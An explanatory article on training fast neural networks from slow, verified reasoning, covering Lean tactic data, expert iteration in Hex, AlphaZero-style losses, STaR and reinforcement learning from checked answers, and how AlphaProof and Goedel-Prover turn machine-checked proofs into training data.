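# Training fast neural networks on the output of slow, verified reasoning

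## What does it mean to distil slow reasoning into a fast network?

Distilling slow reasoning into a fast network means training the network on answers that the slow reasoning produced, so that it can later suggest or give the answer in one or a few passes. The slow reasoning may be a long search, which some problems require. A program that proves theorems, for example, may try thousands of steps that lead nowhere before it finds the few that work. It may also be the working that a language model writes out before it answers, since a model often does better on hard problems this way. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already used a version of distillation in 1959. The method is more attractive when a second program can check the answers before the network is trained on them, and the clearest case is mathematics written in a formal language.

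### One theorem, six training examples

If "p or q" is true, then "q or p" is true. In symbols, this is p ∨ q → q ∨ p, where p and q are any two propositions. *Tactics*, a chapter of an official Lean textbook, proves it in five lines. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool in which people and programs can write proofs under rules exact enough for a computer to check every inference. A proof written this way is called a formal proof.

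While a proof is under construction, Lean displays the current goal: the statement still to prove, with the hypotheses available for proving it. A tactic is a command that closes a goal or replaces it with others, ideally simpler ones. The proof of the little theorem takes six tactics. (The sign ⊢ separates the hypotheses from the statement to prove.)

| Open goal | Tactic that worked | Tactics left on the longest branch |
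|---|---|---|
| ⊢ p ∨ q → q ∨ p | `intro h` (assume "p or q", and call it h) | 4 |
| h : p ∨ q ⊢ q ∨ p | `cases h` (treat the two possibilities separately) | 3 |
| hp : p ⊢ q ∨ p | `apply Or.inr` (prove the right-hand side) | 2 |
| hp : p ⊢ p | `exact hp` (this is the hypothesis itself) | 1 |
| hq : q ⊢ q ∨ p | `apply Or.inl` (prove the left-hand side) | 2 |
| hq : q ⊢ q | `exact hq` | 1 |

A search that starts without the proof has to find these lines among many bad ones. Some bad tactics fail at once. If the program tries `exact hp` in the third row, Lean returns an error, because p is not the same statement as "q or p", and the goal stays as it was. Lean accepts other bad tactics. If the program applies `Or.inl` in the second row, before splitting into cases, it then has to prove q from "p or q", which is impossible. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*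 (2026) describes a tactic that raises no error as a sound step, even if the proof never closes. The program has to detect that it is making no progress and go back.

The prover keeps track of its attempts in a search tree. *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for proving theorems with language models, describes the usual arrangement, in which each node is a state of the proof and each edge is a tactic leading to a new state. Only one of the tactics tried at a node has to lead to a proof, but the two goals that `cases h` produces must both be proved. Even for this theorem, which is not hard, ten candidate tactics at every state would give a million possible sequences of six tactics.

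Once no goals remain and the checker has accepted the result, the program can discard the failed branches and keep the path that worked. Each row of the table is then a training example, with the goal as the input and the tactic as the output to imitate. The format is the same whether a search or a person found the proof. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) draws 76,003 such pairs from 40,660 proofs in Lean's mathematical library. That is fewer than two per proof, so the toy theorem's proof is longer than average.

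### What the network learns from the pairs

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) writes π(a|s) for the probability of choosing action a in state s, and calls that distribution a policy. In theorem proving, the action is a tactic and the state is what Lean displays. A standard measure of the gap is −log π(a|s), where a is the tactic that worked. The gap is about 0.7 if the network gives that tactic a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gives it a probability of one in a hundred.

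For the six goals in the table, a lookup list would work just as well as the network. The network is more useful for goals that were not in the training data but resemble ones that were. For those goals, its output is a heuristic that often helps but is not guaranteed to be correct.

Many provers also train the network to output a value, which estimates how close a state is to being solved. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, subtracts one point for every tactic and scores a state with several independent goals by its longest branch (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The toy theorem's proof has six tactics, but it would start at −4 on that scale, which is why the table's last column begins at 4.

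Inside a search, the policy picks which tactics to try and the value picks which branches deserve more time. If the right tactic is always among the policy's top two, the million sequences shrink to 64. (The stronger search can then find new proofs to train the next network on, a loop called expert iteration.)

### What "verified" certifies

Lean's tactics are a convenient way to build a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. A small program called the kernel then checks the term. Because the kernel does nothing else, a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted, provided the kernel runs. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which presents an open theorem prover, reports 12 false proofs that an interface accepted because it did not run the kernel.

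The certificate establishes only that this proof proves this formal statement, given the definitions and axioms in use. Lean's reference manual treats what the statement means as a separate question, and no kernel can settle it. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so the kernel will accept a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. Anyone relying on the certificate also has to trust Lean's logic and the kernel's code.

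The certificate also doesn't measure a proof's quality. In one training run of NanoProof, the pruning routine could shorten 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic by deleting unnecessary steps. Without pruning, those steps would have gone into the training data as examples to imitate. The certificate covers only the proof, so a network trained on a million verified proofs is still uncertified and may suggest a nonsensical next step.

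### Internalization

When has a network absorbed a slow procedure, as opposed to picking up a few of its habits? Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, offer an exact definition. Let h_θ be the function that a network computes when its weights are θ. Let P(h_θ) be a slow procedure that may consult this network as often as it needs to, but may not change its weights. New weights θ′ internalize the slow procedure if, for every input x,

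h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x)  and  Time(h_θ′, x) < Time(P(h_θ), x).

In words, the new network gives the same output as the slow procedure on every possible input, and always gives it sooner. The definition rules out changing weights because otherwise training itself could count as the slow procedure, and the definition would cover far more than intended.

Samuel's checkers program shows the definition at work. In place of a network it had a simple formula h that scored board positions. The slow procedure looked ahead, say by one move a and one reply b, and computed

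P(h)(x) = max_a min_b h(x_ab),

where x_ab is the position after both moves. That is the best score the player can secure if the opponent always picks the most damaging reply. Training then adjusted h so that scoring x directly came out close to the number the lookahead had produced. For a language model, the slow procedure is chain of thought: the model writes T pieces of text one after another, the last being the answer, and each piece costs a pass through the network over an ever longer text. After internalization a single pass over the question has to yield the same final answer.

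In machine learning, distillation usually involves two separate models, a teacher and a student. The teacher is typically large and the student small, so the saving comes from the student's size. In the definition above, the old and new networks belong to the same family and differ only in their weights, so the saving comes from making fewer calls. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the older word for this second approach. The same language model is the teacher when it writes intermediate text and the student when it answers without it. A purely symbolic solver fits the definition less well because it contains no earlier network to improve on. The loose sense of "distil" covers all of these cases.

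The labels "System 1" and "System 2" come from dual-process theory in psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thought and System 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning. Anthony and colleagues used System 1 for a neural network and System 2 for the tree search that trains it. Yu and colleagues used System 1 for a language model answering directly and System 2 for the model writing intermediate text before it answers.

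"Every input" is a severe condition, and trained networks usually miss it. Tsilivis and colleagues found that their own did, most visibly on problems drawn in a different way from the training problems. They therefore add a looser definition. Fix a distribution D of questions x with correct answers y, and a loss ℓ that scores mistakes. The new network internalizes the slow procedure approximately if it is faster and

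| E[ℓ(h_θ′(x), y)] − E[ℓ(P(h_θ)(x), y)] | ≤ ε,

where E is the average over D and ε is a small tolerance.

This condition is much weaker than it may look, because it compares average scores rather than individual answers. If the slow procedure is wrong on 5% of questions and the fast network is wrong on a different 5%, the two disagree on 10% of questions and still satisfy the condition with ε = 0. The condition also doesn't cover questions from outside D.

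Exact agreement isn't always desirable, though. A theorem can have many proofs, and a network may find a valid one that differs from its teacher's. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* counts any proof that the kernel accepts as a success, whether or not it matches the reference. Exact agreement would also limit a student to the accuracy of a mediocre teacher. On a toy task, joining up the last letters of given words, Yu and colleagues had a slow method that was right 44.5% of the time. They ran it eight times per question, kept only majority answers, and trained a model on those. The resulting model got 98.0% right without the intermediate step, although by the strict definition it had failed to internalize its teacher.

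### Guiding a search or replacing it

How much a network's mistakes matter depends on how its output is used. In AlphaProof, the network suggests tactics to a search, Lean executes them, and only a complete proof that passes the check counts. Suppose the network puts most of its probability on the premature `Or.inl` in the toy theorem. The search spends some time trying to prove q, fails, and moves on to another tactic. If the network is wrong often enough, the search runs out of time and returns no proof, but it doesn't accept a false theorem.

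A guide can therefore be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. Kripner and Straka have their network propose six tactics at a state. They run each one in Lean immediately and discard the invalid ones, so five of the six can be bad as long as the other leads to a proof.

When the network answers alone, without the search and the check, as in the last-letter task, a bad suggestion becomes a wrong answer. The network scored 98.0% on the 200 test questions, so it got four wrong, and nothing in the output distinguishes those four from the other 196. That accuracy is good enough for many purposes, but the answers are unverified, unlike a checked proof, even if every training example was checked.

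Some systems check their output without searching. A language model can write an entire proof in one go, and Lean then accepts or rejects the whole thing. Hsiang and colleagues support this method as well as step-by-step search. In terms of trust, it belongs with using a network to guide a search, because the check protects the user more than the search does, and a bad attempt wastes only the time it took.

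A network can gradually take over the work of search. As AlphaProof trained, it needed less and less search to get the same results. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulated steps of search per problem, a level that earlier versions could not reach with vastly more. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026) describes an extreme case, a solver designed around search for completion problems with plenty of clues. Its network learned to produce the whole solution at once, and search no longer improved accuracy. The solver still checked each answer exactly and abstained when the check failed, so it did not output the network's mistakes.

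## How can a search procedure train the network that guides it?

A search guided by a network usually finds better steps than the network would choose alone, so those steps can serve as training examples for the network. The retrained network then guides the search better, which makes the next batch of examples better too. Anthony and colleagues called this loop expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex.

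### Expert iteration, line by line

The algorithm combines a tree search, which Anthony and colleagues call the expert, with a neural network, which they call the apprentice.

1. Start with a network, which may be untrained.
2. Put the network into the tree search as a guide.
3. Let the network play against itself, and collect positions from those games.
4. Run the search on each position, and record its answer as a training target.
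5. Train a new network on the pairs of positions and targets.
6. Put the new network into the search, and return to line 3.

The search analyzes one position at a time, and only the network generalizes the results to other positions. The speed of learning depends on how much better the search plays than the network guiding it, which limits what the next network can gain, and on how much of that advantage the next network picks up. Without line 6, the network could at best approach the strength of the original search.

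Line 4 takes nearly all the computing time, since a search is orders of magnitude slower than a pass through the network. But separate machines can search separate positions, and each answer takes up less than a kilobyte.

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a similar early program by Samuel, which trained its scoring formula on lookahead scores from games against a fixed copy of itself. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, trained its network on how often the search had visited each move and on who won the game. Both programs guarded against getting worse. Samuel's fixed copy was updated with the adjusted formula only if the adjusted version beat it, and a new AlphaGo Zero network had to win 55% of its games against the previous best network to replace it.

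### How the search arrives at an answer

The search in the Hex experiments is Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many games that begin with it. In each simulation, the program walks down the tree of positions it has already explored. At a position s it picks the move a with the highest total of

r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c·√(log n(s) / n(s,a)) + w·π(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1).

Here n(s) is the number of simulations that have reached s, n(s,a) is the number that then played a, and r(s,a) is the sum of their results. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is large for moves with few visits, so that a little bad luck doesn't rule a move out. The third comes from the network and is absent in an unguided search. When a simulation leaves the explored tree, the program plays random moves to the end of the game, then updates the counts along the path. After 10,000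 simulations, it plays the move with the most visits.

The network's influence on a move shrinks as the search visits that move more often. Anthony and colleagues set w to 100, so a move with a network probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 50 before its first visit, 0.5 after 99 visits and 0.05 after 999. Simulation results can therefore outweigh a bad suggestion from the network.

### Two training targets

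The simplest target is the move a* that the search chose. As with tactics, the loss is then

L = −log π(a*|s).

Anthony and colleagues proposed using the whole distribution of visits instead:

L = −Σ_a [n(s,a)/n(s)] · log π(a|s).

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the search divides its 10,000 simulations among them as shown below. Two networks fail to rank move A first, but they make different mistakes.

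| Move | Search visits | Target: chosen move | Target: visit shares | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 4,500 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| C | 500 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

With the chosen move as the target, both networks have a loss of −log 0.40, or about 0.92, because the loss depends only on the probability of A. With visit shares as the target, Network 1 has a loss of 0.88, close to the minimum of 0.86, and Network 2 has a loss of 1.84. This difference is sensible, because the search found B almost as good as A and had mostly stopped exploring C. The ranking of the unchosen moves is also useful when the network guides later searches.

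There are targets in between. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula, which raises each visit count to the power 1/T before turning the counts into shares. In the example, T = 1 gives the visit shares, T = 0.5 gives about 0.55, 0.45 and 0.01, and as T approaches zero all the weight moves to A.

A network that also estimates values needs a target for them, and the final result of the game will do. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, trains both outputs with a single loss, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give as

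L = (z − v)² − Σ_a [n(s,a)/n(s)] · log π(a|s) + c‖θ‖².

The value v is the network's prediction and z is the actual result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The last term discourages large weights. AlphaZero dropped the 55% test and updated one network continually, starting from random play. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games and only 64 to train the networks. In a 100-game match the program didn't lose once to Stockfish, a champion chess engine, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. (AlphaProof later applied this style of training to proofs in Lean.)

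### What happened in Hex

Anthony and colleagues ran an unguided search on 100,000 positions from a 9×9 board, then trained one network on the search's chosen moves and another on its visit shares. The networks were about equally good at predicting the search's move, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7% respectively. But the network trained on visit shares played better, by 50 ± 13 Elo. On the Elo rating scale, a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%. The error rate doesn't reflect this difference in playing strength because it counts a near miss and a blunder equally.

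The drawback of these first positions was that they came from games the search had played. A network playing on its own makes different mistakes and soon reaches positions that the search would have avoided. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyzed how much harm this can do in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They considered a task of T steps, with a penalty of at most 1 per step, and a network that disagrees with its teacher on a fraction ε of the states the teacher reaches. One early mistake can take the network into unfamiliar states, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. In the worst case, this adds T²ε to the total penalty. With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, the added penalty is 25, half the maximum possible total.

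Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network acts, the teacher labels the states it reached, and the network trains on these and all the earlier data. The extra cost then grows only as uTε, apart from a constant, where ε is the network's error rate on the states it visits and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the 25 in the example falls to 0.5. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

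In Hex, three rounds of DAgger, each with 100,000 new positions, made the network 120 Elo stronger. Some of that gain may come from having four times as much data, because the experiment had no comparison network trained on 300,000 extra positions from the search's own games. The final network won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search that had taught it, which is too close to half to show that the network was stronger. But it chose its moves without any lookahead, while the search ran 10,000 simulations per move.

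The same network was even more useful as a guide. A guided search won 97% of its games against an unguided search with the same number of simulations. This comparison slightly favors the guided search, because consulting the network made each simulation take about twice as long. But an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original unguided search.

When the loop was repeated, later networks comfortably beat the searches that had trained earlier ones. Anthony and colleagues found that expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner than REINFORCE, a method that trains a network on the results of its own games without any search. Expert iteration worked better still when each round added to the old data instead of replacing it, which is DAgger with a teacher that keeps improving. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a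 former champion program with hand-written Hex knowledge, when both used 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many.

### Why small gains in a guide matter

A network that often disagrees with the search can still help it a lot, because the benefit multiplies over a sequence of steps. Suppose a solution takes d steps and a program samples whole attempts until one succeeds. If it picks each step correctly with probability p, an attempt succeeds with probability p^d, so the program needs 1/p^d attempts on average. For a five-step solution, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the average from 100,000 attempts to 32.

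Even raising p by 10%, say from 0.50 to 0.55, divides the number of attempts by 1.1^d, which is 1.6 for five steps and 6.7 for twenty.

The formula assumes that only one step is right at each point, that p is the same at every step, that the choices are independent, and that the program starts over after each failure, having learned nothing from it. Real searches usually do better, because several different steps may work and a tree search can return to the promising part of a failed attempt. If a checker could immediately confirm that a step led towards a solution, five steps would take 5/p samples on average, or 50 at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.5. The better guide would then reduce the number of samples only fivefold. Lean falls between these extremes, because it immediately rejects only some of the bad tactics.

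Assuming equal probabilities can also make a problem look easier than it is. If a guide finds four of the steps with probability 0.9 but the fifth with probability 0.001, the program needs about 1,500 attempts, almost entirely because of the fifth step.

### Sampling and filtering in language models

Monte Carlo tree search has to visit the same states repeatedly for its averages to be informative, which is difficult in ordinary text because so many sentences could come next. A simpler approach is to have a language model write complete solutions and keep the ones that reach the right answer.

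Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a training loop this way in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, a handful of worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a dataset. They discarded the solutions with wrong answers, trained the original model on the rest, and used the new model to write the next batch. Sampling and filtering replace the tree search, but the filter never improves, so all the progress has to come from better samples.

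STaR is also an approximate form of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model to earn more reward. Let x be a question, y its correct answer, and r̂ and ŷ the reasoning and answer that the model writes. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the expected reward J increases fastest in the direction

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ],

where the sum runs over the questions and 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every wrong attempt therefore drops out, exactly as it does in the filter.

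On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after training to answer directly. STaR raised that to 72.5%, close to the score of a model thirty times larger. On grade-school word problems, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct training.

STaR's filter checks the answer but not the reasoning. On a question with five options, a model that guesses is right 20% of the time, and the bad reasoning behind those correct guesses goes into the training data. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more correct solutions by sampling more randomly, but this let in more faulty reasoning and made the models worse. A model trained with STaR also still has to write out its reasoning, though it needs fewer attempts to find a good solution.

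Reinforcement learning from checked answers takes the idea further by learning from failures as well. One common method samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts score +0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones score −0.25 and become less likely. (Some versions also divide these scores by their spread.)

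DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method to train its R1 models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) credit outcome-based rewards with producing long chains of thought. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the first model, R1-Zero, learned without human-written reasoning. DeepSeek used simple rules to compare the model's answers with known ones, run its code and check its formatting. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a stage much like STaR, in which it generated candidate solutions, selected the best and trained on them along with other data.

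The reward can also come from a formal verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a specification. The average reward on held-out problems started at 0.022 and ended at 0.539. It peaked before the end of training, then fell while the reward on the training problems rose to 0.752, so the later gains didn't carry over to new problems.

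Some language-model projects keep the tree search. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) starts with a model trained on 15,000 chess positions and a stronger model's explanations of them. The trained model suggests moves and evaluations to guide a search, and is then trained on the improved explanations.

### When the loop stalls

A loop that learns from successes needs some to start with. If all eight attempts in a group fail, each attempt's reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model doesn't change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was beyond the model. By the earlier arithmetic, a group of eight has a 0.008% chance of containing a success if one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, and a 22% chance if one in 32 does.

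*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard problems often stay unsolved for many training steps and then suddenly become solvable. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that DAPO, a popular training method, skips problems on which every attempt fails. Skipping them avoids wasted updates, but the model then learns nothing directly from the problems it most needs to learn from.

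STaR had the same problem. The loop failed to start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition. Larger models improved at first but stopped once they solved no new training problems. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the model the correct answer as a hint on problems it had failed, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint from the training example. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32%. On the word problems, however, hints raised the final score only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

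Another remedy is to make the problems easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems as simpler variants and raises the difficulty as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. Unlike a failed proof search, even a random game of Hex provides something to learn from, because every game has a winner.

The loop also stalls when the search is no better than the network. If the visit shares match the network's own probabilities, training on them changes nothing. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) states that the search must produce a policy that does at least as well as the old one from every state and better from at least one. Shifting probability towards moves with higher values guarantees this if the values are exact, but can make the policy worse if they are estimates.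 Suppose move A wins 60% of the time and move B 50%, but the value network puts B at 65%. The search may then favour B, and training on its visits will make the network worse.

AlphaZero doesn't guarantee improvement when it runs few simulations, according to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026). The paper instead uses Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant that repeatedly discards the weaker candidate moves and trains on estimated values rather than visit counts.

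Search is harder to fix when its model of the game is inaccurate. MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero, learns a model of how the game works and uses it to search. In experiments from *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), more simulations improved MuZero's play in the Atari game Breakout, but the search still didn't outperform the policy network alone.

Even when training works well, search adds less as the network improves. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) measured how much tree search added to networks from three stages of a Hex training run. The gain was 481 Elo early on, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end, although each figure comes from a separate tournament with its own scale. They also found that differences between search methods compounded over training. With the same network, their new search method was only about 65 Elo stronger than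 a simpler one. After full training runs, the program trained with the new method beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273, while the one trained with the simpler method lost to it by 540 to 108.

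## How do machine-checked proofs become training data for a theorem prover?

A theorem prover can learn from its own searches much as a Hex program does, with proofs in place of games. A Hex program can generate all the new positions it needs by playing from an empty board, but a prover needs a separate supply of formal statements to prove. People have written far fewer of these than problems in ordinary language. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, addressed the shortage by using machine translation to turn ordinary-language problems into formal statements.

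### AlphaProof's problems

Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion weights, in three stages. They began with about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of public code and mathematics. Next came about 300,000 pairs of goals and tactics from the human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. This stage taught the network to write tactics and gave it a first estimate of how many steps a proof still needed. It was cheap, at about 10 TPU days. (A TPU is a chip that Google designs for AI, and a TPU day is one such chip running for a day.)

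In the third stage, AlphaProof learned from its own proofs, which required problems to prove. Hubert and colleagues gathered about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro translate each one into Lean many times. This translation, called autoformalization, produced about 80 million formal statements and took about 100,000 TPU days, more than the roughly 80,000 that AlphaProof then used to learn to prove them.

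The translator was also trained on checked output. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them, and Gemini generated more reasoning in the same style. The translator then made new attempts at problems with a known correct translation, and a version of AlphaProof using little compute tried to prove each new statement equivalent to the known one. When it succeeded, the attempt and its reasoning were added to the training data, which grew from about 7,000 examples to about 70,000. This is the STaR method with a theorem prover selecting which attempts to keep. Even so, the final translator correctly translated only 60% of a test set of 50 olympiad problems.

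### Why a wrong translation can still be a useful exercise

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive real number x. The translator might write "≥ 1" by mistake. The resulting theorem is different but still true, and its proof contains valid steps.

Or the translator might leave out the word "positive". The statement is then false, since x = −1 gives −2, and a program that looked only for proofs would use up its search budget without finding one. AlphaProof therefore chooses at random, on each attempt, whether to look for a proof or a disproof. A disproof is a proof of the negation, in this case that some x makes x + 1/x less than 2, and the kernel checks it like any other proof. The step that proposes x = −1 becomes a training example for finding counterexamples.

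The kernel checks each proof against the formal statement, so a wrong translation can't put false steps into the training data. A wrong translation does matter when someone wants to know whether the original problem has been solved, and it can also be a poor exercise. If the mistranslated hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and the prover only practices spotting contradictions.

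Hubert and colleagues found that incorrect translations took up little of AlphaProof's time because it often settled them quickly. However, quickly disproving an incorrect translation doesn't give AlphaProof the practice it would get from the intended problem. The translator correctly translated 81.3% of the algebra problems in its olympiad test but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems, and combinatorics was also AlphaProof's weakest subject by far. A shortage of correctly translated practice problems may be part of the reason, although combinatorics proofs may also be harder to find.

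Practice at disproving statements helped AlphaProof at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that...". Gemini produced 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried for up to ten minutes to refute each one. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

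### From a search to a training batch

A scheduling program called the matchmaker selects the problems AlphaProof attempts. It gives priority to new problems and to problems that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It lowers the priority of problems that AlphaProof always solves or never solves, and permanently drops a statement after a disproof. Each failure also raises the search budget for the next attempt, up to a cap.

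AlphaZero chooses a move, plays it and searches again. AlphaProof has no opponent and no need to commit to a step, so it grows a single search tree until it finds a proof or disproof or runs out of budget. Its network therefore learns the tactics on the path that completed the proof, whereas AlphaZero's learns to predict how often the search visited each move. Each training batch takes 10% of its pairs from Mathlib and 90% from proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof has found, so failed searches contribute nothing. The Mathlib share presumably keeps the network trained on mathematics that rarely comes up in competition problems.

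### Evidence that the network became a better guide

A prover can solve more problems because its network has improved or because it searches longer. Hubert and colleagues separated these effects by testing versions of the network from different points in training. With the search fixed at 4,000 simulations per problem, solve rates on problems outside the training set rose during training. Later versions also needed far less search to get the same results, and the final one could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations.

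Memorization is an unlikely explanation. The general text in the first stage may have included discussions of old olympiad problems, but it contained no Lean code, and Hubert and colleagues removed near-copies of the test problems from the translated set. All the versions shared that first stage, so it can't explain the differences between them.

Search still improved the final network's results a lot. The table gives results for 258 non-geometry problems from past olympiads and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

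| Computing per problem | Method | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours takes 360 times as much computing and solves about 27 more olympiad problems.

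The last two rows come from test-time reinforcement learning, which trains the network further on one hard problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem by simplifying it, generalizing it, proposing lemmas or looking for analogies, and a conventional program makes small systematic changes to the hypotheses and goals. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then runs its whole training loop on the variants and the original problem, starting from the general network. It solves the easier variants first, and the tactics that work on them may also work on the original.

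The result is a heuristic tailored to one problem. Some of the gain may come from extra computing, because the longest ordinary search in the table had only a hundredth of the 50-day budget. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems this way, taking two to three days on each. One was problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Even with 500 TPU days per problem, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of past olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

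### What failed searches can teach

Throwing away failures is a choice, and an earlier prover did the opposite. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, presented GPT-f, a prover from OpenAI for a formal language called Metamath. After each search, they labelled every goal the search had visited. A goal was positive if the search had proved it, even if the final proof didn't use it, and negative otherwise. They trained the network to predict the label and used its predictions to decide which goals to work on in the next round. If a tactic left several goals to prove, GPT-f multiplied their estimated chances:

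V(g) = Π f(g′),

where f(g′) is the predicted probability that the search can prove g′, and the product runs over g and the other goals that the same tactic produced. Two goals with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 therefore get a joint value of 0.4.

This value estimate improved the results. A network with 700 million weights initially proved 42.56% of a set of held-out theorems. After two rounds of training on newly found proofs, it proved 43.15% without the value estimate and 47.21% with it. A smaller network gained more from the proofs alone, rising from 34.79% to 38.34%, and reached 40.70% with the value estimate.

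In GPT-f, a negative label means only that a search failed to prove the goal within its limit of 128 expanded goals, so some goals with negative labels are hard but provable. The value function therefore estimates whether the current prover can prove a goal. This estimate is useful for directing the search, but a low one can become self-fulfilling if it leads later searches to avoid a hard goal because earlier searches failed on it. Polu and Sutskever limited this problem by labeling a goal positive if any search had proved it, no matter how many others had failed.

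AlphaProof trains its value estimate only on goals that have proofs, so it estimates how long a proof will be if there is one. In the toy theorem from the opening section, the prover reaches a dead end when it has to derive q from "p or q". GPT-f would label this goal negative, whereas AlphaProof would never train on it. AlphaProof's estimate would be an extrapolation from provable goals that look similar, and might well be too optimistic, so the prover would have to discover by search that nothing works. On the other hand, AlphaProof doesn't learn to avoid a goal just because a weaker version of itself once failed to prove it. Polu and Sutskever compared having a value estimate with having none, so their experiment doesn't show which labels are better.

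A failed proof can also contain good steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses Lean's response to each tactic as a reward, in addition to the result for the whole proof. On miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly high-school competition problems, this raised one prover's score by 2.5 percentage points with 64 attempts per problem, compared with 1.2 points for whole-proof rewards alone. The gain is small, but the method adds little computation because Lean has to run the tactics anyway.

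### Expert iteration on whole proofs

Expert iteration also works without a search tree or a value estimate. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write a complete proof in one go. In each round, a prover attempted 16 proofs of every statement, Lean checked them, and one correct proof per statement, picked at random, went into the training data. An existing model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, was the prover in the first round. Each later prover started from the same base model and trained on all the proofs collected so far.

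Lin, Tang and colleagues filtered translations more strictly than the AlphaProof team, keeping only statements that compiled in Lean and that another language model judged faithful. The table shows how the training data grew. Lean Workbook, an existing collection of 140,000 formal statements, was available from the start.

| Round | Translated statements available | Of these, with a proof | Lean Workbook statements with a proof |
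|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 72,400 | 20,600 |
| 2 | 270,000 | 128,700 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 24,400 |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 25,400 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 27,800 |
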